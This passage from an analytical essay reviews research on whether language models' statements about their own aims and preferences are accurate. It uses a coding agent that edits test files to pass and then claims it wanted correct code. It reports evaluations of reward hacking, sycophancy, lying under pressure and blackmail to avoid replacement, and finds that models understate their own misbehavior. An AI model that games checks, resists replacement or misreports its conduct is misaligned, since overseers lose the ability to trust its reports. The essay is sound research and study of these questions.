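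Some labels do not come from a human judgment of this kind but can still be predicted from the text. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to predict the strength of two competing beliefs, one learned in training (the capital of France is Paris) and one asserted in the prompt (it is Rome). Singh and colleagues later trained a simple classifier that received only the initial activations for two of the names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. It predicted the strengths as well as the models did, or better. Someone who knows how common a name is may therefore be able to guess how firmly a model holds on to facts about it, without access to the model's internal states.

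### Saying where the change is

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues designed a test with such criticisms in mind. The prompt contains ten labeled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The text is the same every time, and only the first token of the answer counts, so the model can't learn anything from its own output.

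A model guessing among the ten words would be right 10 percent of the time. On average, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters was right in 54 percent of trials with an injection, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion in 44 percent, and Gemma 3 with 12 billion in 66 percent. These figures overstate the models' general accuracy, since the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. In trials without an injection, Gemma correctly answered "none" 88 percent of the time and Llama 63 percent, though Llama's rate fell to 13 percent when the labels were digits in shuffled order.

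Zou and colleagues then searched among the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens. In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers strongly influenced whether it reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which word it named. The researchers could, for example, combine a run with an injection at the third word and a run with an injection at the seventh, so that the middle-layer heads behaved as in the first run and the later heads as in the second. The model then named the seventh word in about 38 to 40 percent of trials and the third in only 3 to 5 percent. If the middle-layer heads behaved as though there had been no injection, the model tended to answer "none" even when the later heads had the right location.

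This answers part of the objection from the gaslight trials. A model that could detect only that something was odd would name the right word about once in ten attempts, so these models use more specific information. Zou and colleagues also argue that detecting an internally caused anomaly is a form of introspection under Lindsey's criteria, and that the critics draw the boundary of introspection in the wrong place. However, a model could locate a change without being able to identify its meaning.

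### Predicting oneself better than others can

*Looking Inward*, by Binder and colleagues, tests for privileged access in another way, by comparing a model with an outsider. One model was trained to predict its own behavior, and a second was trained to predict the first model's behavior from the same records. The first model did better, so it seems to have had access to information about itself that the records did not contain. Singh and colleagues note that this ability came from special training, and that the model might just carry out its usual computation and read off the result. That would still be useful to an investigator of aims, because a correct report of what the model would do is a true prediction whether or not the model has looked inward.

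Results from models without special training are mixed. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested whether a model's answers to questions about language match its own knowledge better than they match another model's. Any advantage mostly reflected how similar the models were, and a model's answers matched a close relative's knowledge about as well as its own. People would get the same result if they described English grammar from general facts about the language instead of consulting their own knowledge of it.

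*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for a range of newer models. In one task, a model had to say, without reasoning first, what the fifth or tenth word of a reply would be. In another, it had to predict which of two actions it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length. Models usually predicted their own behavior more accurately than other models did ($p = 0.021$). But this result averages over the other models. It matters more whether the best of them could match the model's predictions about itself, which is the comparison that Song and colleagues' definition of introspection calls for.

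The dilemma task comes closer to testing statements about aims than any task discussed so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sometimes gives a different answer immediately than it reaches after thinking. Naphade and colleagues asked it to predict its considered choice before it had written any reasoning, and found that the prediction was closer to that choice than its immediate answer was. The task doesn't show how the model made the prediction, and asking for a considered choice may only have prompted it to consider the dilemma more broadly.

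### Preferences learned by choosing

To check a model's report of a preference, a researcher needs to know what the preference is. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to choose on behalf of invented characters whose tastes followed randomly chosen weights, and found that the models could then report those weights fairly accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated this with open models and looked at what happened inside the network.

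One of their characters, Gregor Samsa, has to choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. His liking for a machine is

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

where $x_i$ is the machine's value on attribute $i$, the fraction rescales that value to between 0 and 1, and $p_i$ is a random weight between −100 and 100. A weight of −100 on noise and −40 on price would mean that he prefers a quiet machine even if it costs a good deal more. The model never sees the weights. In training it sees pairs of machines and learns which one he would pick. Because the weights are random, common sense about washing machines is no help.

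Afterwards the researchers inferred the model's preference weights from its choices. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. They had never trained it to answer that question, and it couldn't consult its earlier choices.

A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 learned to make good choices before it learned to report its preferences accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the preference weights inferred from its choices correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was acting on. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. For a while, then, the model acted on a preference but gave a mostly wrong account of it, though nobody had rewarded it for concealing anything. Two smaller versions chose well but gave reports that tended to be the reverse of their choices, which the researchers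 could not explain.

The difference seems to lie in where the network stores the preference. Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training layer by layer and found that the version with accurate reports held its preferences five or six layers earlier than the one with inaccurate reports. They then took a smaller version that had not learned to report accurately and trained it while allowing changes only in the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate. They suspect that a preference has to be stored early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use it. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied the more general question of which representations a model can put into words.

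Atkinson and colleagues also wanted to identify accurate reporters without checking their reports. They made 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two sets of estimates. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same components contributed to both tasks in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. Both tasks relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, while in the others reporting relied most on layer 38 and choosing on layer 49.

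This is the best evidence so far that a model's statement about what it favors can share a cause with its choices. But the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so the method can't classify a single model with confidence, and a low score is only weak evidence that a model reports inaccurately. The preferences are also much simpler than most aims. The model holds them on behalf of Gregor Samsa, so they explain its choices only when it is choosing for him.

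The experiment suggests a possibility that the earlier readings did not include. Post-training could have taught the coding agent to favor passing tests, but stored that preference where the processes that answer questions cannot access it. Its answer "to make the code correct" would then be false, but the agent would not be lying. Asking again, or training the agent to be honest, might not make the answer accurate.

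### Asking changes what there is to report

An answer could also depend on a state that exists only because someone asked. Reporting an emotion can change it in people, and Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, looked for something similar in eight small and medium-sized models. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. The researchers trained probes to read from the activations how happy, interested, focused and impulsive the model was, though they don't claim that the models felt anything. After each turn, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9 in a copy of the conversation.

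They compared the rating with the probe reading at two moments, during the model's last reply before the question and at the start of its answer. If a model's happiness rating depended on its happiness before the question, as measured by the probe, conversations with higher probe readings should have had higher ratings. But when the earlier reading differed by one standard deviation, ratings differed by an average of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the state. With the later reading, they differed by 0.09 to 0.33.

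The rating question changed the reading, typically by about three standard deviations from its value at the same point after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the last reply, which mentions no inner state, moved it just as far. Some of this shift may reflect only that the model was about to write a single digit, which is unusual in the middle of a conversation. But little of what one reply normally shares with the next was left when the model chose its number. Readings at the start of two successive replies normally had a correlation of 0.50, while the reading at the start of the answer to the rating question had a correlation of only 0.12 with the reading at the same point after the ordinary message.

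The ratings depended on the activations at that later point. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with any other in only 9 of the 32. A model's rating of its own state also rose and fell with its rating of the user's state. An investigator who tested only whether changing the state changed the rating would have concluded that the ratings were reports of that state, without noticing that they could almost as well have been reports of something else. Larger models, up to the largest tested at only 27 billion parameters, separated ratings of their own state from ratings of the user's somewhat better, but their ratings were no more closely tied to the particular state being rated.

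Investigators can question a copy of an agent so that the question doesn't affect what the agent does later, but the question still changes the state of the copy that answers. The model could in principle look back at activations from before the question, which remain available to it, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it does. An aim in the weights should be less vulnerable because the weights stay fixed, though information about how the aim was affecting the model at the moment of the edit might still be lost by the time someone asks.

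### Telling a reaction from a report

Most of these experiments show that a model's words depend on some state, which is what Šekrst's causation condition requires. It is harder to show that the words are about that state. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The message would be reliable and would depend on the state, and no one could have guessed it from reading the conversation. But the rule would only react to the state, as a smoke alarm reacts to smoke, without representing it.

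Words can even identify a state correctly while describing it wrongly. Šekrst and Geld discuss an Anthropic tool that uses two modified copies of a model. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to recover the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activation is close to the original. A description can therefore succeed by letting the second copy recover the right activation, even if the description is false. Similarly, the coding agent might reliably say "to make the code correct" when it is in a particular state, such as having changed a file that the user didn't mention, without that being its aim.

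Singh and colleagues ask for evidence of a separate process that represents the state, and for tests in which a reaction and a report would lead to different answers. This is compatible with the finding that accurate reporters use the same components to choose and to report, if the paths to the choice and the report separate after the state. An aim should affect both the choices and the statement, and the path to the statement should include a representation of the aim that can be wrong without changing the aim.

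To run the test on the coding agent, researchers would first need a way to change its aim internally, for example so that it favors correct programs, passed tests or short programs. They would confirm each change from the agent's choices on tasks where these aims lead to different actions. Then they would ask each version what it was trying to do, in the same words and after the same conversation. If the answer were only a reaction to the change, the agent might mention that something had changed or give its stock reply less often. A report would name the right aim each time. The researchers would also need versions with an unrelated disturbance, which should not alter the stated aim, and versions in which only the prompt is changed, to describe a programmer who cares only about passing tests.

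Passing that test would make the agent's statements good evidence of its aims, but a well-tuned reaction could pass it too. To tell a report from a reaction, researchers could look for a change inside the network that makes the agent misstate its aim while still pursuing it. If they could use such a change to make the agent claim any of the three aims, whichever one it had, they would have found what its statement draws on, and it would be distinct from the aim. If every change that altered the statement also altered the agent's choices, the statement would look more like another effect of the aim, as a limp is an effect of a sore foot. The experiments with injected concepts have come some way toward telling reports from reactions. Removing refusals made Gemma report many more injections, so something in it must have registered them while it was still answering "no".

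## Do a model's statements about its aims predict what it does?

An investigator can test whether an agent's statements predict its actions by asking for a statement, watching the agent act, and comparing the two. This doesn't require settling whether the statements are reports, reactions or stock phrases. Economists similarly compare the preferences people express (stated preferences) with those an observer infers from choices that have consequences (revealed preferences), and the two often differ.

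A model's statement about what it will do can be accurate without showing that the model knows anything specific about itself. A man who says he slows down when he sees a police car is probably right, but anyone could have predicted that, because almost every driver does it. A model that correctly predicts it would refuse to help with a bomb may only know that AI assistants generally refuse. To find out whether a statement is informative about the model that made it, a researcher needs to compare its accuracy with a baseline, which is how well someone could have predicted the same behavior without asking that model about itself.

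### The same question about AI agents in general

In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar built such baselines into a large test. Their nine behavioral evaluations measure, among other things, whether a model lies under pressure, breaks an airline's rules when a customer insists, or blackmails someone to avoid being replaced. They tested six small and medium-sized models, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran each of the last three with and without reasoning text, for twelve entries in all.

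Each evaluation measures behavior under many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and the user then insists on a different option. The conditions are school and university subjects, and the evaluation measures how often the model gives up its correct answer in each. Blandfort and Pawar describe the situation to the model and ask in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. They then calculate the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the subjects. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behavior, and 0 means they don't help tell high rates from low ones. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0 percent for every subject, which scores 0.

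Measured rates are uncertain. If a model would abandon 30 percent of its correct answers in the long run, a sample of 20 questions will often show 20 or 40 percent. Even a perfect forecaster's predictions would therefore correlate with the measured rates at less than 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation such a forecaster could reach, which they call the noise ceiling, and left out cases where it was below about 0.71. Without that estimate, a low score could mean either that the model predicted badly or that there was too little reliable variation to predict.

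The table gives the average correlations. For the last column, the researchers predicted each model's behavior from the average of what the other models said about themselves.

| What the researchers showed | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

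Seeing the exact items helped, but the median score was still only 27 percent of the noise ceiling. The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking about the model itself. The advantage of other models' answers probably comes partly from averaging, which cancels out individual errors. In a stricter comparison, which scored each model's answers separately, they fitted its own behavior at +0.27 and the other models' behavior at +0.25.

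Models were no better than an outside analyst at using their own records. When Blandfort and Pawar showed a model its measured rates under other conditions, its predictions reached +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached +0.28. The average behavior of the other models was the best predictor, at +0.53, and using it doesn't require asking the model anything.

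This would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would then be nothing particular to each model for it to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is to know with

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's behavior and the average behavior of the others, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. If these were 0.6 and 0.9, about 56 percent of the reliable variation would be specific to the model. The estimate is only about 4 percent for accuracy on exam questions, since models find the same subjects hard, and about 10 percent for an evaluation of reward hacking, in which an exam awards the most points for an answer that the model believes is wrong. It reaches about 97 percent for the airline agent. The failure of self-report is therefore most telling on the airline tasks. It is least telling on exam accuracy,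 and only slightly more telling on reward hacking, the behavior closest to editing a test file.

The airline tasks are also the weakest test, because they take many steps and the model sees only the opening situation when it makes its prediction. A model might know its own tendencies well and still fail to foresee how a long argument with a customer would go. When the model was shown the exact opening, questions about the model itself predicted its behavior better than questions about AI agents in general, by 0.20 on both airline measures. This advantage may not reflect self-knowledge, since other models' answers about themselves predicted the behavior about as well or better. Each correlation also rests on only seven conditions.

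### The favorable bias

The one reliable effect of asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, was that they gave more favorable estimates. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behavior, models estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below that of a capable AI agent in the same situation. The difference narrowed to 9 points when they were shown the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves slightly higher than the AI agent.

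This flattering answer was sometimes the more accurate one. On reward hacking, models given only a description of the situation understated their own rate by 2 points and overstated the general agent's by 31. But in the blackmail scenarios and others like them, they understated their own rate by 33 points and the general agent's by 17.

In a version of the experiment that changed only the subject of the question, models answered exactly 0 in 72 percent of cases about themselves and 49 percent of cases about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar think this is because "would you" prompts a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while the general question prompts an estimate of how often such things happen. If so, the self-directed answer is more like an avowal in Moran's sense than a forecast. It could be sincere and still predict behavior poorly, like a smoker's promise to quit.

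Describing the test in more detail made models' predictions less accurate when the behavior would reflect badly on them. A small Gemini model predicted on average that it would take the points in 75 percent of the exam cases. When the researchers spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer, its prediction fell to zero. An investigator who asks a coding agent whether it would "cheat by editing the tests" should expect the same effect.

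Models might also know the truth and hide it. Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions, where respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them. Comparing lists with and without the sensitive item gives its rate without anyone having to admit to it. Across four evaluations and six models, the correlation was 0.00. The technique didn't uncover hidden self-knowledge, though the researchers concede that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

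### Larger models and the limits of the score

Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behavior. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, the self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models. The plausible range for the difference is −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement can't be ruled out. When the larger models did predict better, they also predicted the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own, which suggests a better understanding of AI assistants in general.

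The scoring method also leaves out one kind of accurate statement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never misbehaved in the blackmail and similar scenarios, and because a correlation needs variation, Blandfort and Pawar dropped these cases. If either model had said "I would never do that", it would have been right about those scenarios, but its score would not have reflected this. The study is therefore better evidence of whether models know where they are likely to misbehave than of whether a flat denial is true. It also doesn't show whether these models behaved well because they recognized a test.

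### Training on a model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar then tried to teach models self-knowledge. They fine-tuned four models, training each one further on a small set of examples drawn from its own measured answers to questionnaires about its traits. Among other things, each model had to learn how much more readily it claims a trait by answering "yes" than by answering "no". After this training, all four predicted this difference for new kinds of question much better than before.

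The training also changed the behavior that the models were learning to predict. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behavior before training and 0.85 with its behavior afterwards, so to some extent they described how it used to behave. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because each round of training on a model's record makes the record out of date. This may not be a serious obstacle, since the behavior of Llama 3.3 70B changed the most, yet its predictions fitted its new behavior (0.93) better than its old behavior (0.74). *Introspective Coupling* (2026) likewise reports that several open models, after training to explain their own behavior, gave explanations that matched their current behavior better than their original behavior, even though the training examples never changed.

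A bigger problem is that the gains were narrow. Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the kind of training used in *Looking Inward*, in which a model learns to predict properties of its next reply to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on that task rose from 46 to 74 percent, but its self-reports in the evaluations hardly improved, from +0.18 to +0.19. They hypothesize that the model's activations already contain information about its next reply while it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to its words. How often the model does something across many situations, they suggest, depends on the weights and may not be represented in the activations for a single prompt. If they are right, aims are especially hard for a model to report, since an aim is by definition a pattern across situations.

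### Working out a model's priorities from its decisions

A correlation shows whether a model can predict when it is likely to do something, but not whether it can describe the trade-offs it is making. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied the second question in medical diagnosis. A model reads about a patient and can diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. In separate prompts, the researchers ask the model for the probability that the patient is ill, its decision, and how bad each possible error would be relative to the others.

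Suppose the probability of illness is $p$, a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, a missed illness costs $c_{FN}$, and deferring costs $c_{\text{defer}}$. The expected costs of the three actions are then

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_{\text{defer}}$$

Suppose a model gives a 0.2 probability of illness and states that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and that deferring is as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.8 for diagnosing the illness, 2 for ruling it out and 1 for deferring. Given these statements, the model should diagnose the illness. If it rules the illness out instead, it is acting as though a missed illness had a loss of less than 4, since $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$.

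One such choice could be a slip, so Yamin and colleagues fit the costs to many decisions at once. They assume that a model usually, but not always, picks the cheapest action, with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{-L(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-L(a')}}$$

where $L(a)$ is the expected cost of action $a$. In the example, the probability of ruling out the illness is about 14 percent if a missed illness costs 10 and about 45 percent if it costs 2. The decision therefore favors the lower cost, and the fitting procedure looks for the costs that make all the observed decisions most likely. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful.

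The researchers applied this to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using cases of heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models generally exaggerated how much more weight they gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm. The table shows the percentage of decisions that each set of costs accounts for.

| Model | Costs the model stated in general | Costs it stated for the particular patient | Costs inferred from its decisions |
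|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 |

The priorities that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning matched its decisions less often than choosing at random among three actions, which would match about 33 percent. The comparison favors the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were tested on. For Llama, the inferred costs match decisions barely better than the stated ones, perhaps because its decisions don't follow any fixed set of costs very closely.

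The inferred costs also depended on the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability of illness to the description of the patient, the models deferred less and the inferred cost of deferring rose. A model's account of its priorities could therefore be accurate when a case is presented one way and wrong when it is presented another way, and an investigator who asks in general terms wouldn't know which presentation the answer fits.

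### How the form of the question moves the gap

A gap between what models say and what they choose can also come from the way researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, January 2026) compared stated and revealed preferences in 24 models. To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked each model to choose between two abstract values at a time, from a set of 16 that included truthfulness and privacy. To measure revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which it had to choose between two actions that served different values. They then ranked the values by each method and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

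When models had to pick one option every time, the agreement between their answers to abstract questions about values and their choices in dilemmas varied widely from model to model. The researchers then let models answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, and ranked the values using only the remaining answers. Agreement rose considerably, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they also allowed these answers in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models, because some of them hardly ever chose an action.

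The first change makes sense if many forced answers were nearly random. A model with no settled view on creativity versus adaptability still has to pick one, and its answer will not predict anything. So a preference that a model volunteers may be fairly informative about what it will choose when it has to. The last result is harder to interpret. "It depends" is a reasonable answer to a hard dilemma, but it can't be used in a ranking, and a near-zero correlation doesn't show that the models acted against their stated values. Agents often have to act without the option of answering "it depends", though they could stop and ask the user.

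Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. The models' choices often moved away from the ranking, and did so consistently in the Claude models. If a model's statement settled its aims, as an avowal would, its choices should have moved toward the ranking.

### Choices the model has to live with

The dilemmas in these experiments are stories, and the model never has to carry out the action it picks. The same is true of *Alignment Revisited* (2025), an earlier comparison of stated and revealed preferences. It left Claude out because Claude's answers to the general questions were too neutral to count as a stated preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a model deciding where to send an imaginary trolley is only stating what it would do. In their August 2026 experiments, 20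 models from ten providers had to choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Many chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This was true even when both kinds of task needed equally long answers, and the difference was larger in more generally capable models. In another, models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Nearly all preferred questions designed to elicit what models write when they can choose any subject, which is mostly contemplative essays on topics such as memory and attention.

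These tendencies are interesting partly because developers have no obvious reason to train them. A company selling an office assistant would presumably want it to sort lists willingly. But it isn't clear that a longer list is a burden to a model, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models experience effort. Their labels could also be misleading, since a model may avoid a category of question because of some other feature the questions share.

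Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models to predict these choices, so the experiments don't show whether a model would report that it avoids unwelcome truths. Asking for predictions would be a good test of self-report, since there is no obviously correct answer for a model to give. The test would still need a baseline, because the models' preferences among types of question were so similar (the typical correlation between two models was about 0.79) that a model could describe itself accurately by describing the others.

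Preferences that look stable when models choose between options may also have little influence elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to each of seven models' choices, and the rankings predicted new choices of the same kind with 94.4 percent accuracy. But offering models outcomes they preferred had no reliable effect on how well they worked, according to Wang and colleagues. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models given no special instructions seemed more concerned for others and the environment in tasks designed to measure their preferences than in strategic games, where they favored their own payoff more than those tasks predicted. This error is in the same direction as the favorable bias, though here the models were making choices, not describing themselves.

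### Models that describe what training taught them

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from fine-tuned models. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could describe behavior they had learned from examples, although none of the examples described it. For instance, a model trained on examples of an assistant that always takes the riskier of two bets may afterwards call itself a risk-taker. It could not have learned this fact about itself from its pretraining text.

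Training a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it hostile or harmful on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models into this condition and then out of it. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models rated themselves. General knowledge of AI assistants can't easily explain this, because all three versions had learned the same things about assistants in pretraining. The result also shows that models' bias toward describing themselves favorably isn't fixed, since the misaligned models gave unflattering answers after training had made them more harmful.

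A model that has learned to play a nasty character might call itself harmful as part of the role. Its statement would still be a useful sign, because playing the role is what makes the model harmful. But it would probably be a coarse sign, and the statements of a model with one specific fault and a pleasant manner might not reveal that fault.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a tiny set of added weights was enough to produce such self-descriptions, and that adding a single fixed pattern to the model's activations reproduced nearly all of the effect. They also found that the ability was specific to particular subjects. This fits the evidence that a model can report preference weights it has learned from making choices, but only if the network stores them where its reports can draw on them.

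Stated preferences sometimes predict the choices of models without special training too. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked whether models act on their preferences without being told to, since a model that didn't could hardly hold back effort in pursuit of its own goals. According to the UK AI Security Institute, where they work, they compared five leading models' preferences with their advice on donations, their refusals and their performance on tasks. Two separate ways of measuring the preferences gave highly consistent results. Blandfort and Pawar count this among several studies in which statements predicted behavior in particular settings, but they note that such studies lack a baseline that leaves the model out.

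A model's statements about what it likes can predict its choices without showing that it likes anything. In *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader cites a study in which models' reports of how motivated they were by various tasks matched the tasks they chose. The reply is that a model reporting how much it likes a task may in effect be predicting how well it will do. A model that says it enjoys programming and then chooses it may only know that it is good at programming.

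### Why the two sets of results differ

The studies of fine-tuned models and *Strangers to Themselves* compare different things. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of one model to see whether its self-description changed when its behavior did. Blandfort and Pawar mostly compared situations to see whether a model could tell where it was more likely to misbehave. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, much as a man may know he has become bad-tempered since changing jobs without knowing which colleagues he snaps at.

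Psychologists have met a similar problem with people. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that attitudes predict behavior well only when researchers measure both at the same level of generality. Someone's opinion of the environment, for example, is a poor predictor of whether they will recycle a particular bottle. A model's general rating of its own harmfulness is at the same level as its general tendency to be harmful, and its ranking of charities is at the same level as its advice on where to donate, but not as the effort it puts into an unrelated task.

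How a model acquired a behavior may also matter. In the fine-tuning studies, the model learns a habit late in training, from examples that all show the same behavior, and is not then trained in what to say about it. An ordinary assistant acquires its habits gradually, and the post-training that produces them also rewards agreeable statements about the assistant. Its self-descriptions therefore have a source other than its behavior, and we would expect the favorable bias if that source often had more influence on them than the behavior did.

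An experiment on coding agents could separate these explanations. Researchers would train copies of an agent on finished work that never mentions aims, so that some copies tend to repair the program and others tend to edit the test file. They would then ask each copy how often it would edit a test file, and how often a capable coding agent would. If only the first answer followed the copy's own habit, the copy would have information about itself that the general question doesn't elicit. If both answers moved together, training would have changed what the copy expects of coding agents in general, and its statement about itself would be right only for that reason.

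The researchers would then give some copies a more selective habit, such as editing the tests only in large projects, and ask how often they would do it in projects of various sizes. From the evidence so far, I expect the copies would answer this less accurately than the general question. The researchers would then put all the copies through ordinary post-training, with graders who reward reassuring answers. If the copies kept the habit but stopped admitting to it, that would explain why a newly fine-tuned model can describe its behavior accurately while a finished assistant mostly describes what a good assistant would do.

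## What an investigator may infer under each reading

If a finished assistant mostly describes what a good assistant would do, its statements about its aims are still evidence, though perhaps not of the aims they describe. The three readings differ on how these statements came about, and what an investigator can learn from them depends on that. The table covers the three readings and Dennett's method, which leaves open whether a statement is true.

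| Reading | What the text is evidence of | What the investigator must show first | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal behavior | How the system was trained, and what else it is likely to write or do | That such words go with that training or behavior more often than without it | That the system has the aim the words name |
| Heterophenomenology | What the system takes its aim to be | Which system is speaking, and that its answers are stable | That the system is right about its aim |
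| Inner speech | How the system reached this answer or action | That changing the text changes the answer or action | That the text is true, or that the system would do the same elsewhere |
| Introspective report | The state that the text describes | That the text depends on that kind of state, in that system, when the conversation stays the same | That other kinds of report are reliable, or that an unreported state is absent |

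Reading a statement as verbal behavior requires the fewest assumptions. An investigator can use the stock phrases that Šekrst traced to infer what kind of post-training a model has had, and a model that uses one of them will probably use others. To learn about the model's other behavior, the investigator has to count how often the phrase accompanies it.

Šekrst proposes a stricter standard for citing a model's statements about its inner states. The statement must stay the same when the question is reframed, even in a way that presupposes the opposite answer, and its "I" must refer to the system each time. If training made that wording the system's default, researchers must also show that the statement depends on an internal state. She would exclude statements that fail this standard, as a court excludes prejudicial evidence, because a sentence beginning with "I" looks like testimony and will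 sway readers. The rule is sensible for a company's public documents, but an investigator who has measured how often certain words accompany an aim needs it less and can give the words whatever weight the counts support, which will often be almost none.

With Dennett's method, an investigator can conclude that the agent takes itself to be aiming at correct code. Šekrst recommends similar restraint, treating a report as data and its content as a hypothesis. Perez and Long suggest comparing the self-reports of models that differ only in some irrelevant respect, such as the order of their training examples. If two such models behave alike but describe themselves very differently, their descriptions probably depend on something other than what drives their behavior.

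On the inner-speech reading, the investigator changes the line about the grader and sees whether the agent still edits the file. If it doesn't, the line helps to explain the original edit but could still be false. METR gives an invented example in which a model receives the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7, and answers 23. A reader can see how the model reached 23, although the dream is made up.

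For the introspective reading, the investigator has to show that the statement depends on the state it describes. *Latent Introspection* (2026) does this by injecting a concept only while the model processes the first turn of a conversation, then asking about it in the second. The transcript is the same with or without the injection, so answers that beat chance must depend on the model's activations. When the model had to pick the injected concept out of nine, its answers carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information, compared with the roughly 3.17 bits needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts with certainty.

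That result doesn't show that a model can report its aims, or even the moods that Martorell and Bianchi asked about. A result for one model may also not hold for another. When Atkinson and colleagues repeated their experiment on learned preferences with two Gemma models, only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, gave strongly accurate reports.

A report can also depend on the right state and still mislead, if someone's words have changed that state. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes self-reports that shifted when a description was framed as offering relief, though the framing had no bearing on the task. The reports may have tracked no real state, or the framing may have changed the models' internal state and the reports described it accurately, as a patient who takes a sugar pill may truthfully report less pain. Either way, the reports were not evidence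 of how the task was going. An investigator who begins "I know you were trying to help" takes a similar risk, because the agent may truthfully report a state that those words produced.

### The coding agent in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability:

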